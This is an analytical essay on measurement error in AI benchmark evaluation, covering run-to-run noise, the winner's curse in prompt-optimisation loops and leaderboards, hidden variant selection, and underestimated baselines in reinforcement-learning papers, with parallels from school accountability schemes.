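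Many published results give only overall scores, so readers can't compare models question by question. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases, based on many pairs of models, is that the standard error of the paired difference between two models, each run once, is about the same as that of a single model's score. For the agent that went from 31% to 33% on 500 tasks, this gives a standard error of 2.1 points, about as large as the gain.

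A plausible explanation for the rule is that most questions are either easy or hard for a given model, so its success rates cluster near 0 and 1. Wang models them with a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Under this model, prediction noise and data noise each make up half of a score's per-question variance, p(1 − p). When two equally good systems have the same success rate on every question, the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores, and the prediction noise from the two systems adds up to a variance of p(1 − p). The rule is less suitable for tests where models mostly guess, and all of Wang's evidence comes from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

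### How much repeated runs help

Wang and Zhou seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, so averaging several runs can make an evaluation much more precise. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of runs would narrow the interval around the median model's score by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that would benefit most.

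These results mostly describe different quantities. Wang measures the noise in a gap between two systems on the same questions, and Zhou and colleagues measure the noise in one system's score. A hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions shows how both can be right. System A has a 90% chance on each of 250 easy questions and a 10% chance on each of 250 hard ones. System B has the same 90% chance on the easy questions but a 20% chance on the hard ones, a true gain of five points. The standard errors, in points, are:

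| Quantity | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of system A | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gain, with different questions for each system | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Gain, with the same questions for both | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Repeated runs reduce the error in system A's score by only a fifth, because most of that error comes from the mix of easy and hard questions. Both systems face the same mix, so the error it causes largely cancels in the paired gain. The remaining error is mostly prediction noise, which ten runs reduce substantially.

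Zhou and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. The prediction variance was 0.054 for GPT-4.1 and 0.041 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the data variances were 0.188 and 0.203. In a paired comparison, prediction noise would make up more than half of the variance if the two models' true success rates correlated above about 0.76 across problems. At a correlation of 0.9, unlimited runs would narrow the interval around the gap by 46%, compared with 12% for the interval around GPT-4.1's own score.

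Temperature is a second reason for the different results. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and their models on average got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of problems. Wang found that prediction noise tends to be larger than data noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at 0.8 but data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At a lower temperature, a model's answers vary less, so its chance of getting each question right moves towards 0 or 1. Less of the variation then comes from differences between runs, and more of it comes from which questions are in the test.

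This probably applies less to agents. Zhou and colleagues asked for one program at a time and caution against extending their result to tasks with several steps or tools. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, agents' results varied between runs even at temperature 0, so averaging repeated runs could still reduce the noise.

In Wang's examples, averaging helped most in a comparison of two training methods that had started from the same model. With one answer per question, their gap on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised it to a convincing 3.5. Two versions of a model that differ only slightly are likely to fail nearly the same questions, so the data noise in their gap is small.

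### What repeated runs on one set-up miss

Averaging over runs reduces only the noise that varies between them. A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it works on, since the agent installs software, runs tests and uses memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

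Anthropic tried six levels of computing resources. According to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), raising resources to about three times each task's specification mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability. For instance, if a computer stops any program that exceeds its memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well. Beyond that level, extra resources helped agents solve tasks that they could not solve before. This second effect is harder to call an error, because the agent did solve more tasks, but it means that a score depends on the computer as well as the agent.

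Suppose differences between laboratories' set-ups have a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated runs on one set-up have a standard deviation of 1.5. A single run then has a total standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. Averaging ten runs on the same set-up lowers it only to 2.1, and more runs cannot lower it below 2. A standard error calculated from the spread among those ten runs would be only about half a point, because it leaves out the effect of the set-up. That effect is the same in every run, so it biases the average, just as a teacher's value-added estimate is biased if the teacher gets unusually motivated students every year.

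Testing both systems on the same computer removes only the effects that are equal for both. If a new version of an agent installs larger software packages than the old one, a tight memory limit will hold back the new version more, and the measured gain will be too small in every run. To try to prevent this, Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Agents ran out of time and hit errors less often than in version 3.0.

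A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Several companies often offer the same open model, and Epoch AI found differences between hosts for every model it tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which the experiment counted as wrong answers. Requests to one host lost the setting for how long the model should reason, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Repeating the test through that host would have reproduced the fault. Epoch AI also tried different prompts and temperatures with one model. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant.

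A judge can likewise be consistent and still too strict or too lenient. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the judges' disagreements over particular responses added another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated ratings by the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. An evaluator who ran one judge many times would therefore get stable results and miss most of the error. Using the same judge for two systems cancels out its general strictness, but not a tendency to favour the way one of them writes.

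## How far the best measured gains fall when they are measured again

Chance is as likely to make a single gain look too small as too large. But when a developer tries several modifications and keeps the one with the highest score, that one probably had better luck than the others, so its score tends to fall when the developer measures it again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. The same regression to the mean inflated the apparent success of Chile's school programme, although the programme selected the lowest scores and developers select the highest.

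### The size of the fall

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread of measured gains × c.

The spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains. The constant c is how many standard deviations, on average, the largest of several normally distributed numbers lies above their mean. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

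Suppose the true gains of four candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²), or 6.3 points, so the best of the four looks, on average, 1.03 × 6.3 = 6.5 points better than the average candidate. The reliability is 4/40, or 0.1, so on average only about 0.65 points of that advantage are real and the other 5.9 are luck.

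Other numbers of candidates and levels of noise give these results:

| Candidates | Noise | Apparent advantage of the best | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Trying more candidates produces a better winner, but when the scores are noisy, nearly all of the extra measured gain is luck. Cutting the noise from 6 points to 1.5 takes about sixteen times as many tasks. With four candidates, that reduction more than doubles the winner's real advantage and makes its measured advantage much smaller.

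These advantages are relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the version the developer started with. If the average change lowers the true score by three points, the highest-scoring of four candidates will appear 3.5 points better than the starting version but actually be about 2.4 points worse.

Keeping a change only if its measured gain is positive adds to the error, even with a single candidate. If a change makes a system six points worse, again with noise of six points, the developer will usually see a loss and reject it. But about one time in six the change will seem to help, and the measured gain will then be about nine points too high on average.

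### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula on a simple self-improving system. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model receives the current instruction, a task description and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The system scores these on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Like most such systems, it uses the same selection set in every round. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), match bank customers' messages to 77 purposes (Banking77), and solve school maths problems (GSM8K).

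To measure how good the instructions really were, Hu and Tang also scored them on 600 held-out items that the system never used for selection. In some runs, they scored every proposed rewrite this way. The first rewrite often helped, but most later ones did harm. Between 4 and 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When the system used 16 items to select a rewrite, between 1 and 51% of the top-scoring rewrite's apparent advantage over the average rewrite in its round was real.

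They then wrote down five hypotheses before starting a larger study with two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They ran the system eight times for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. In the table, the gap is the final instruction's selection-set score minus its held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy since the start. All figures are in percentage points.

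| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The final selection-set score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On a 16-item set, one extra correct answer adds 6.25 points, which can be enough for a rewrite to replace the current instruction. The gap was predicted to shrink with a larger selection set. It clearly did in three of the four cases, but on Banking77 the decrease narrowly missed statistical significance.

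The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains. This happened on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference could easily have been chance. An exploratory study with three runs had suggested that selecting on 16 items would make the model worse at Banking77, by 5.4 points on average. In the larger study, the average loss was 0.6 points and four of the eight runs lost nothing, although selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite would improve the final result, also failed.

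I find the failed predictions useful because they separate two problems that are easy to confuse. A small selection set reliably inflated the score, but it did not reliably make the system choose a worse instruction.

The formula predicted the average overstatement well once it was adjusted for the system accepting only rewrites that seem to help. In the first round, with 16 selection items, the accepted rewrites' measured gains exceeded their real gains by an average of 9.1 points. The basic formula predicts 6.0 points, and the adjusted one predicts 9.0. The predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. The smaller model's gains were overstated by 12.9 points on Banking77, compared with a predicted 7.0, and by 1.9 on TREC, compared with a predicted 5.9. Each of these task averages covers only four to six accepted rewrites.

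The problem might have been limited to poor starting points, since a one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement. Hu and Tang tested this by starting a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a competent instruction. With 16 selection items, the apparent gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, which weakens the statistical tests, but the two halves gave similar results.

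### Overstated scores in prompt optimisers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are published tools that search automatically for better instructions. Both choose among candidates by their scores on a validation set, which plays the same role as the selection set. Hu and Tang ran each tool five times per condition and scored the chosen instructions on the 600 held-out items. Gains are again in points:

| Tool and task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
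|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, the overstatement reached 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 for MIPROv2, though the MIPROv2 figure is uncertain because it comes from so few runs. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they do not contain this error. But someone who runs the tool and relies on its validation score could be badly misled.

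GEPA's larger overstatement comes partly from the number of candidates. Both versions of the GEPA experiment had a budget of 2,250 scored answers, which produced a pool of 91 candidate instructions with 16 validation items but only nine with 256. The formula accounts for the number of candidates and still predicts an overstatement of only 14.1 points on TREC. GEPA builds new candidates from earlier ones that did well on the same validation set, so the whole pool has already benefited from selection before GEPA picks the winner.

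The larger validation set made GEPA's scores much more accurate but did not make its instructions noticeably better. The small set allowed a wider search, which may have made up for its noisier scores. MIPROv2 chose from the same list of proposed instructions with either set, so it searched no more widely with the small one, and on TREC the larger set nearly doubled its real gain. The larger set also required sixteen times as many evaluations.

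All of these experiments test written instructions for fairly short questions. Agents add variation from one run to the next, which Hu and Tang expect to make the winner's curse larger.

### Measuring improved agents again

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, ran a similar process on agents. In each round, a language model read records of the agent's attempts and proposed two changes to the harness, or scaffold. The agent ran four times with each change on 48 travel-planning tasks. The process kept the better of the acceptable versions and ran it four more times before the next round.

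In three of the rounds for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, the second measurement was clearly lower than the first. Scores are out of 100:

| Round | Previous version | New version when chosen | New version measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 28.1 | 32.7 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 28.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |

The three changes seemed to add 15.4 points in total when the process chose them. By the second measurement they had added 6.3.

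Choosing the better of two candidates does not fully explain falls this large. A single run had a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the standard deviation of a four-run average is about 1.15 points. By the formula, picking the higher of two such averages should add at most about 0.65 points, but these scores fell by three points on average. Tian and colleagues give these three rounds as examples from ten accepted changes, and their falls may be among the larger ones. Some versions also varied more than the typical one, and the same version's score could differ by up to five points between nights.

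For Qwen3.5-9B, the process accepted three changes. When measured again, their scores went from 38.0 to 37.7, from 37.9 to 36.6 and from 37.4 to 39.0, so their average did not change. In two of the three rounds, the process accepted the lower-scoring candidate because the agent never used the tool that the other one added. Luck has less influence when the choice doesn't depend on the highest score, but with only three changes, the stable average could also be due to chance.

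Tian and colleagues also measured the first and last versions again for several other models. In the first three rows below, the process had used a single run for each measurement. For Gemma, it had used four each time, but on different days and machines.

| Model | Gain recorded during the process | Gain measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, without extended reasoning | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with extended reasoning | 14.8 | 5.3 |
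| hy3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The average gain fell from 9.3 points to 5.0. Some of this drop is probably due to changed conditions. In the second row, for instance, the starting version also scored about 12 points lower the second time. But selection alone can inflate a score substantially. Tian and colleagues calculate that when each candidate is run once, choosing the best of 10 to 30 could inflate its score by up to five or six points on average, or half that if each is run four times.

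The researchers held out 72 other tasks to check that the gains were not specific to those 48. On the held-out tasks, the final harness scored 13.3 points higher than the original with the 4B model and 11.9 points higher with the 9B model, compared with gains of 14.3 and 5.6 points on the 48. So the agents did improve, although the measured gains from most of the individual steps may have been too high.

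### When a lucky score becomes the next baseline

A self-improving system compares each new candidate's score with the score of the last version it accepted. If that earlier score was too high, the system can reject a better candidate. Suppose the accepted instruction has a true accuracy of 50% but scored 62% by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 56% is an improvement, but if it scores 56%, the system rejects it.

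This happened in an earlier series of experiments by Tian and colleagues. One version of the harness had an unusually good evaluation, and its score became the baseline. The process then rejected the next eight candidates, although their scores were within the noise. After that, the researchers remeasured every version they accepted.

Hu and Tang found signs of the same effect, which they call lock-in. With 16 selection items, the measured gains of rewrites accepted in later rounds were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 in the first round. The errors still accumulated, and by rounds 11 to 20 the current instruction's score on the selection set was about 13.6 points too high.

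It isn't clear how many good rewrites were lost to lock-in. In some of the runs where every proposed rewrite was scored, only 1.7% of those from rounds 11 to 20 beat the current instruction on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But most of the held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of a gain measured on 600 items, so many of them may not have been real.

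Lock-in may even protect a system whose proposals are mostly harmful. In one small test on TREC, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every round, so that an old lucky score could no longer serve as the baseline. Across three runs, the system accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, but its final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to settle the matter, but removing one source of bias may not improve the final system.

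### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores, so the top score is the highest of many noisy measurements and tends to overstate that model's true success rate. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two simulated models whose true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%. On 500 tasks, the weaker model wins 43% of the time. The winner scores 51.5% on average, about 1.2 points above its true rate. When the true rates are ten points apart, the better model nearly always wins and the overstatement almost disappears.

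They then examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026, which had 173 systems, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They resampled the benchmark's tasks and estimated that luck had added about 0.9 points to the leaders' scores, which would be 78.3% without it.

If all 173 systems had been equally good and their luck unrelated, the winner's score would have been nearly five points too high. The actual error is much smaller because only a few systems had a realistic chance of coming first, and because all the systems were tested on the same 500 tasks, so their luck was related.

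The estimate of 0.9 may still be somewhat low. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the 500 tasks at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score fell by an average of 1.96 points. This kind of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so the equivalent drop for all 500 would be 1.96/√2, or about 1.4 points.

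The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.9 points by which the later leaders' scores were too high. An increase this small is weak evidence that the new system is better than the old one. It could still be real, because the previous record holder had probably been lucky too, and some of the luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

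Xu and colleagues also estimated which ranks each system might have held with a different sample of tasks. The top two systems could each plausibly have finished anywhere from first to sixth. Grouping systems whose plausible ranges all include the same rank puts 13 of the 173 in the top tier. Wider ranges, meant to cover 95% of the possible ranks instead of 80%, would put 24 there.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest figures, 3.86 and 3.07, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

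These estimates cover only luck among the systems on the leaderboard. They leave out any advantage from tuning a system to a benchmark's public tasks or from privately testing versions that the developer never submitted.

### Variants that never appear on the leaderboard

A company can test many versions of a model privately and submit only the best. Singh and colleagues found that before one release, Meta had tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 models on a platform that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. Outsiders usually can't tell how many variants a company tried, so they can't calculate how much to adjust the best one's score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence.

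How far the best score falls when it is measured again depends on how similar the variants are, since testing 27 identical models gives a company no extra chances at a lucky score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are independent, the best one will be about 2.0 points too high on average. If they have a correlation of 0.46, it will be about 1.5 points too high, and at 0.92, about 0.6.

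The correlation between models' results on individual questions can be a poor guide to the correlation between their overall scores. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small Qwen model. The variants gave the same result on most questions, with a correlation of about 0.9, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. The overall score was the equally weighted average of two benchmarks, one with about 14,000 questions and the other with about 1,300. The smaller benchmark supplied 91% of the chance variation in the overall score, and the variants agreed less on it. The correlation between overall scores also depends on what is treated as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of individual questions.

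They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection therefore matters only for the few larger leads, because ordinary noise makes the order of most neighbouring models uncertain anyway.

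The leading model was one of the three exceptions. Its lead was 2.61 standard errors, well above the 1.64 needed in a test that ignores hidden selection. But if the provider had tried 27 variants, the lead would be convincing only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after a fuller allowance for uncertainty. In comparable families of public models, the lowest correlation between any pair was never above 0.79. The third-placed model led by 1.81 standard errors, which would stop being convincing if its provider had tried three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model led the next by 3.01 standard errors, which was convincing even allowing for 27 variants.

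The figure of 27 comes from a different platform, and Yang and Chen do not claim that any of these providers tested hidden variants. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask providers for the number of candidates they tried and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. The record is needed because the calculation does not cover a provider who keeps designing new variants in response to the scores.

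## Whether the baseline was measured fairly

The winner's curse inflates the later of the two scores. A baseline that is too low inflates the gain just as much, because

measured gain = true gain + error in the later score − error in the baseline.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks both before and after training, but a fault in the first test lowers its score by five points. The measured gain will average five points. More runs would reduce the noise but, as with the constant bias in a teacher's results, would not remove the five-point error. If the fault had lowered both scores by five points, the errors would have cancelled out.

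Baseline errors also make low starting scores coincide with large gains. Suppose four laboratories apply the same useless training method to this model. All of them measure 60% afterwards, but their baselines are 60%, 57%, 54% and 50%. Their gains are 0, 3, 6 and 10 points, and a reader might conclude that the method helps weak models most. Regression to the mean has a similar effect. Suppose there is no real improvement, so a baseline X and a later score Y are the same fixed true value plus independent errors with variance v. The covariance between X and the gain, Y − X, is −v, and the variance of the gain is 2v. The correlation between X and the gain is therefore −v/√(v × 2v), or about −0.71.

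### How schools gain from a low starting score

Sorting bias depends on which students a teacher gets, but a school can also influence the starting score. North Carolina's accountability scheme, which began in 1996–97, paid a bonus to a school's staff if students' scores exceeded a target based on their earlier scores. Doing very well one year therefore raised a school's target for the next, which gave it a reason to hold back (economists call this a ratchet effect).

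*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2015) tested whether schools raise scores less when those scores will become their own baseline. It compared schools that end at fifth grade (K–5) with schools that end at eighth (K–8). When students leave a K–5 school, their fifth-grade scores become another school's baseline, whereas a K–8 school keeps them for three more years and has to beat those scores itself. After the accountability scheme began, fifth-grade scores rose by 8.8 points on the state's scale in K–5 schools and 7.3 in K–8 schools, after adjusting for student and teacher characteristics.

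That difference of 1.5 points could have come from other changes, such as families moving between districts. Macartney therefore subtracted the same difference for fourth grade, where K–5 schools also had a future target to protect. Fourth-grade scores rose by 7.5 and 7.1 points, a difference of 0.4. That leaves about one point, which Macartney estimated at 4.7 to 5.9% of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. A comparison with schools that end at sixth grade gave 3.9 to 5.6%.

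This evidence is fairly strong but indirect. It assumes that no other change varied by both school type and grade, and there were only about 97 K–8 schools, most of them rural. Nobody observed teachers holding back. Macartney infers that reduced effort explains more than half of the effect, and that principals moving teachers between grades explains some of the rest. The test scores were accurate, so a better test would not have revealed the problem.

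In England, infant schools teach children until age 7 and then pass them to junior schools, while all-through primary schools keep them until 11. The assessment at age 7 was therefore an infant school's final result, but a primary school's baseline for measuring its own later progress.

FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) reports that infant schools' results were only slightly higher than primary schools' until 2003, while external markers graded these assessments. The gap widened sharply after teachers took over the grading. When infant schools merged into all-through primaries, their apparent advantage faded. Between ages 5 and 11, children in separate infant and junior schools made about the same progress as children in primaries.

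The date of the change and the results of the mergers are good evidence that incentives affected the assessments. It is harder to tell which schools graded inaccurately, since generous grading by infant schools would produce the same gap as strict grading by primaries. FFT Education Datalab concludes that primaries were mostly responsible, and describes their grading as caution in a subjective judgement rather than cheating. A later analysis of about 100,000 pupils in 2,400 schools, reported by the British education magazine Tes, found that infant schools were more likely than primaries to award the higher grade to pupils with the same test score. This comparison doesn't show which kind of school graded accurately either.

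Junior schools could do little about a baseline someone else had set. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) still describes a bias against them. According to the Department for Education's *Primary school progress measures*, the age-7 assessments stopped being compulsory in 2023–24, and an assessment in the first year of school will replace them as the baseline. Low scores on the new assessment would still make a school's later progress look better.

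The evidence is weakest for teachers who set their own starting points. Some American districts judge teachers partly by whether students meet targets that the teachers chose at the start of the year. This rewards teachers for choosing easy targets, but researchers know little about how teachers choose their targets in practice.

### Low baselines in papers on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Several papers reported that this worked with surprisingly little information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave rewards at random to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.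 Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a smaller version of the model on a single problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) re-examined these two papers and five others. It compared each paper's baseline score with either the model developer's official score or a score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models under one protocol. In most of the seven papers, the reported baseline was well below the comparison score. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

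Applying the standard baselines to the two papers gives these results on MATH-500:

| Training | Model | Reported baseline | Standard baseline | Reported gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49% | 64.3% | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49% | 64.3% | 29.1 | about 14 |
| One example | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 64.3% | 28.4 | 15.1 |
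| One example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column is the trained model's published score minus the standard baseline. The two scores come from different set-ups, so this is only a rough correction. If the standard protocol would also have raised the trained models' scores, the gains shown there are too small. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without retesting the trained models. Their review gives good reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but it doesn't establish the correct size.

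### Why the original models scored too low

A common cause is the format of the answer. The checking program usually looks for the final answer inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX, so a model that solves the problem but writes the answer in an ordinary sentence may get no credit. Training can teach the model to use the box, which raises its score even if its mathematics is no better.

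Wang and colleagues tested how much of the gain could come from learning the answer format. They rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter model for any answer the grading program could read, right or wrong, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 29 points. Training on one example with rewards for correct answers produced a score 7.4 points higher than that. Learning the format could therefore explain most of the headline gain, but not all of it. In another experiment, they gave no reward and only encouraged more varied output. The score rose by 27.4 points after 20 training steps, and they suspected that format was again the reason.

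The version of this model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions started at 73.4%. Training on one example raised its score by only 1.2 points, and training on 1,209 examples raised it by 2.2. We would expect small gains like these if the original model's problem was mostly the format.

Even the way a computer stores a model can change the baseline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% as downloaded, but 39.6% when the training software saved the same untrained model with more digits of precision. The trained versions used the higher precision, so measuring their gain from the reported baseline of 36.0% makes it 3.6 points larger than measuring it from 39.6%. Wang and colleagues disclose the difference and correctly note that it doesn't change their conclusions, but many published gains are smaller than 3.6 points.

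Prompts can matter much more. A chat template is a set of markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Base models learn to continue ordinary text and are not trained on these markers. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the official template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from about 72% to about 51%. The instruction-trained version lost only 1.4 points.

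Without the template, the model scored 72% before training, which is higher than the roughly 70% it reached after training on random rewards. Depending on whether the baseline is 49%, 64% or 72%, the trained model gained about 21 points, gained 6, or lost 2. Each baseline is accurate for its own prompt, so none is the model's one true starting score. But a developer who wants to know whether training was worthwhile should compare the trained model's score with the best score available from changing the prompt alone.

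Sampling settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points on small benchmarks. Another setting, which limits the model to its more probable next words, moved scores by up to 8 points. Short limits on answer length also lowered scores, because a model that runs out of space before giving its answer gets no credit.

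*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' secondhand summary of the review, lists similar causes for the other papers. In one, the original model reportedly scored higher with the usual boxed format than the trained model did. In another, the evaluators used a temperature of zero, which the model's documentation advises against.

### A reply about prompts

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which the Spurious Rewards team published after the criticism, reports that their results held across several prompts. The team also found that adding meaningless placeholder text ("lorem ipsum") to the question raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points. This was better than all the existing prompts they compared it with, including the one from Hochlehnert's protocol. Asking the model to solve the problem using Python raised its score by 15.0 points.

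The reply supports part of each side's case. If random rewards help under several prompts, one badly chosen prompt can't explain the whole effect. But a nonsense prompt with no training raised scores almost as much as random rewards did, which supports Chandak and colleagues' main point that changing the test set-up can raise scores about as much as training. The original paper presented the random-reward result as a warning about conclusions drawn from Qwen models, since the effect often failed to appear in other model families. It never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics.

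The *Spurious Rewards* paper accepted at ICML in 2026 reports the same gains and attributes them to the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can change the model. This limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already did often, even when the rewards carry no information. On this account, the rise in scores is real but comes from behaviour the model had learned earlier.

### What remains under one protocol

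Hochlehnert and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the models before and after training in the same way. They used the same hardware and software, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged three runs on the larger benchmarks and ten on the smaller ones. On MATH-500, substantial gains remained:

| Starting model | Before | Best version with reinforcement learning | Developer's instruction-trained version |
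|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 83.9% | 77.1% |

These gains of 15 to 22 points are far larger than the noise between runs, but they may include some learning of the format. Measured from the 72% that Wu and colleagues got without a template, the 7-billion-parameter maths model's gain would be about 7 points instead of 15. For both maths models, the developer's own instruction training had achieved slightly more, so a paper that compared its method only with the base model would have left out the strongest available alternative. Some agent-memory methods also lose much of their gain when compared with a stronger baseline.

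The results were worse for models that already reasoned well. One starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Open-RS3, which added reinforcement learning to that model, had a published score of 46.7% but averaged 29.7% over ten runs in the retest. Its gain over the starting model was 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 2.1 points from variation between runs. Another model, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6, and it gained a similar amount on the 2025 competition.

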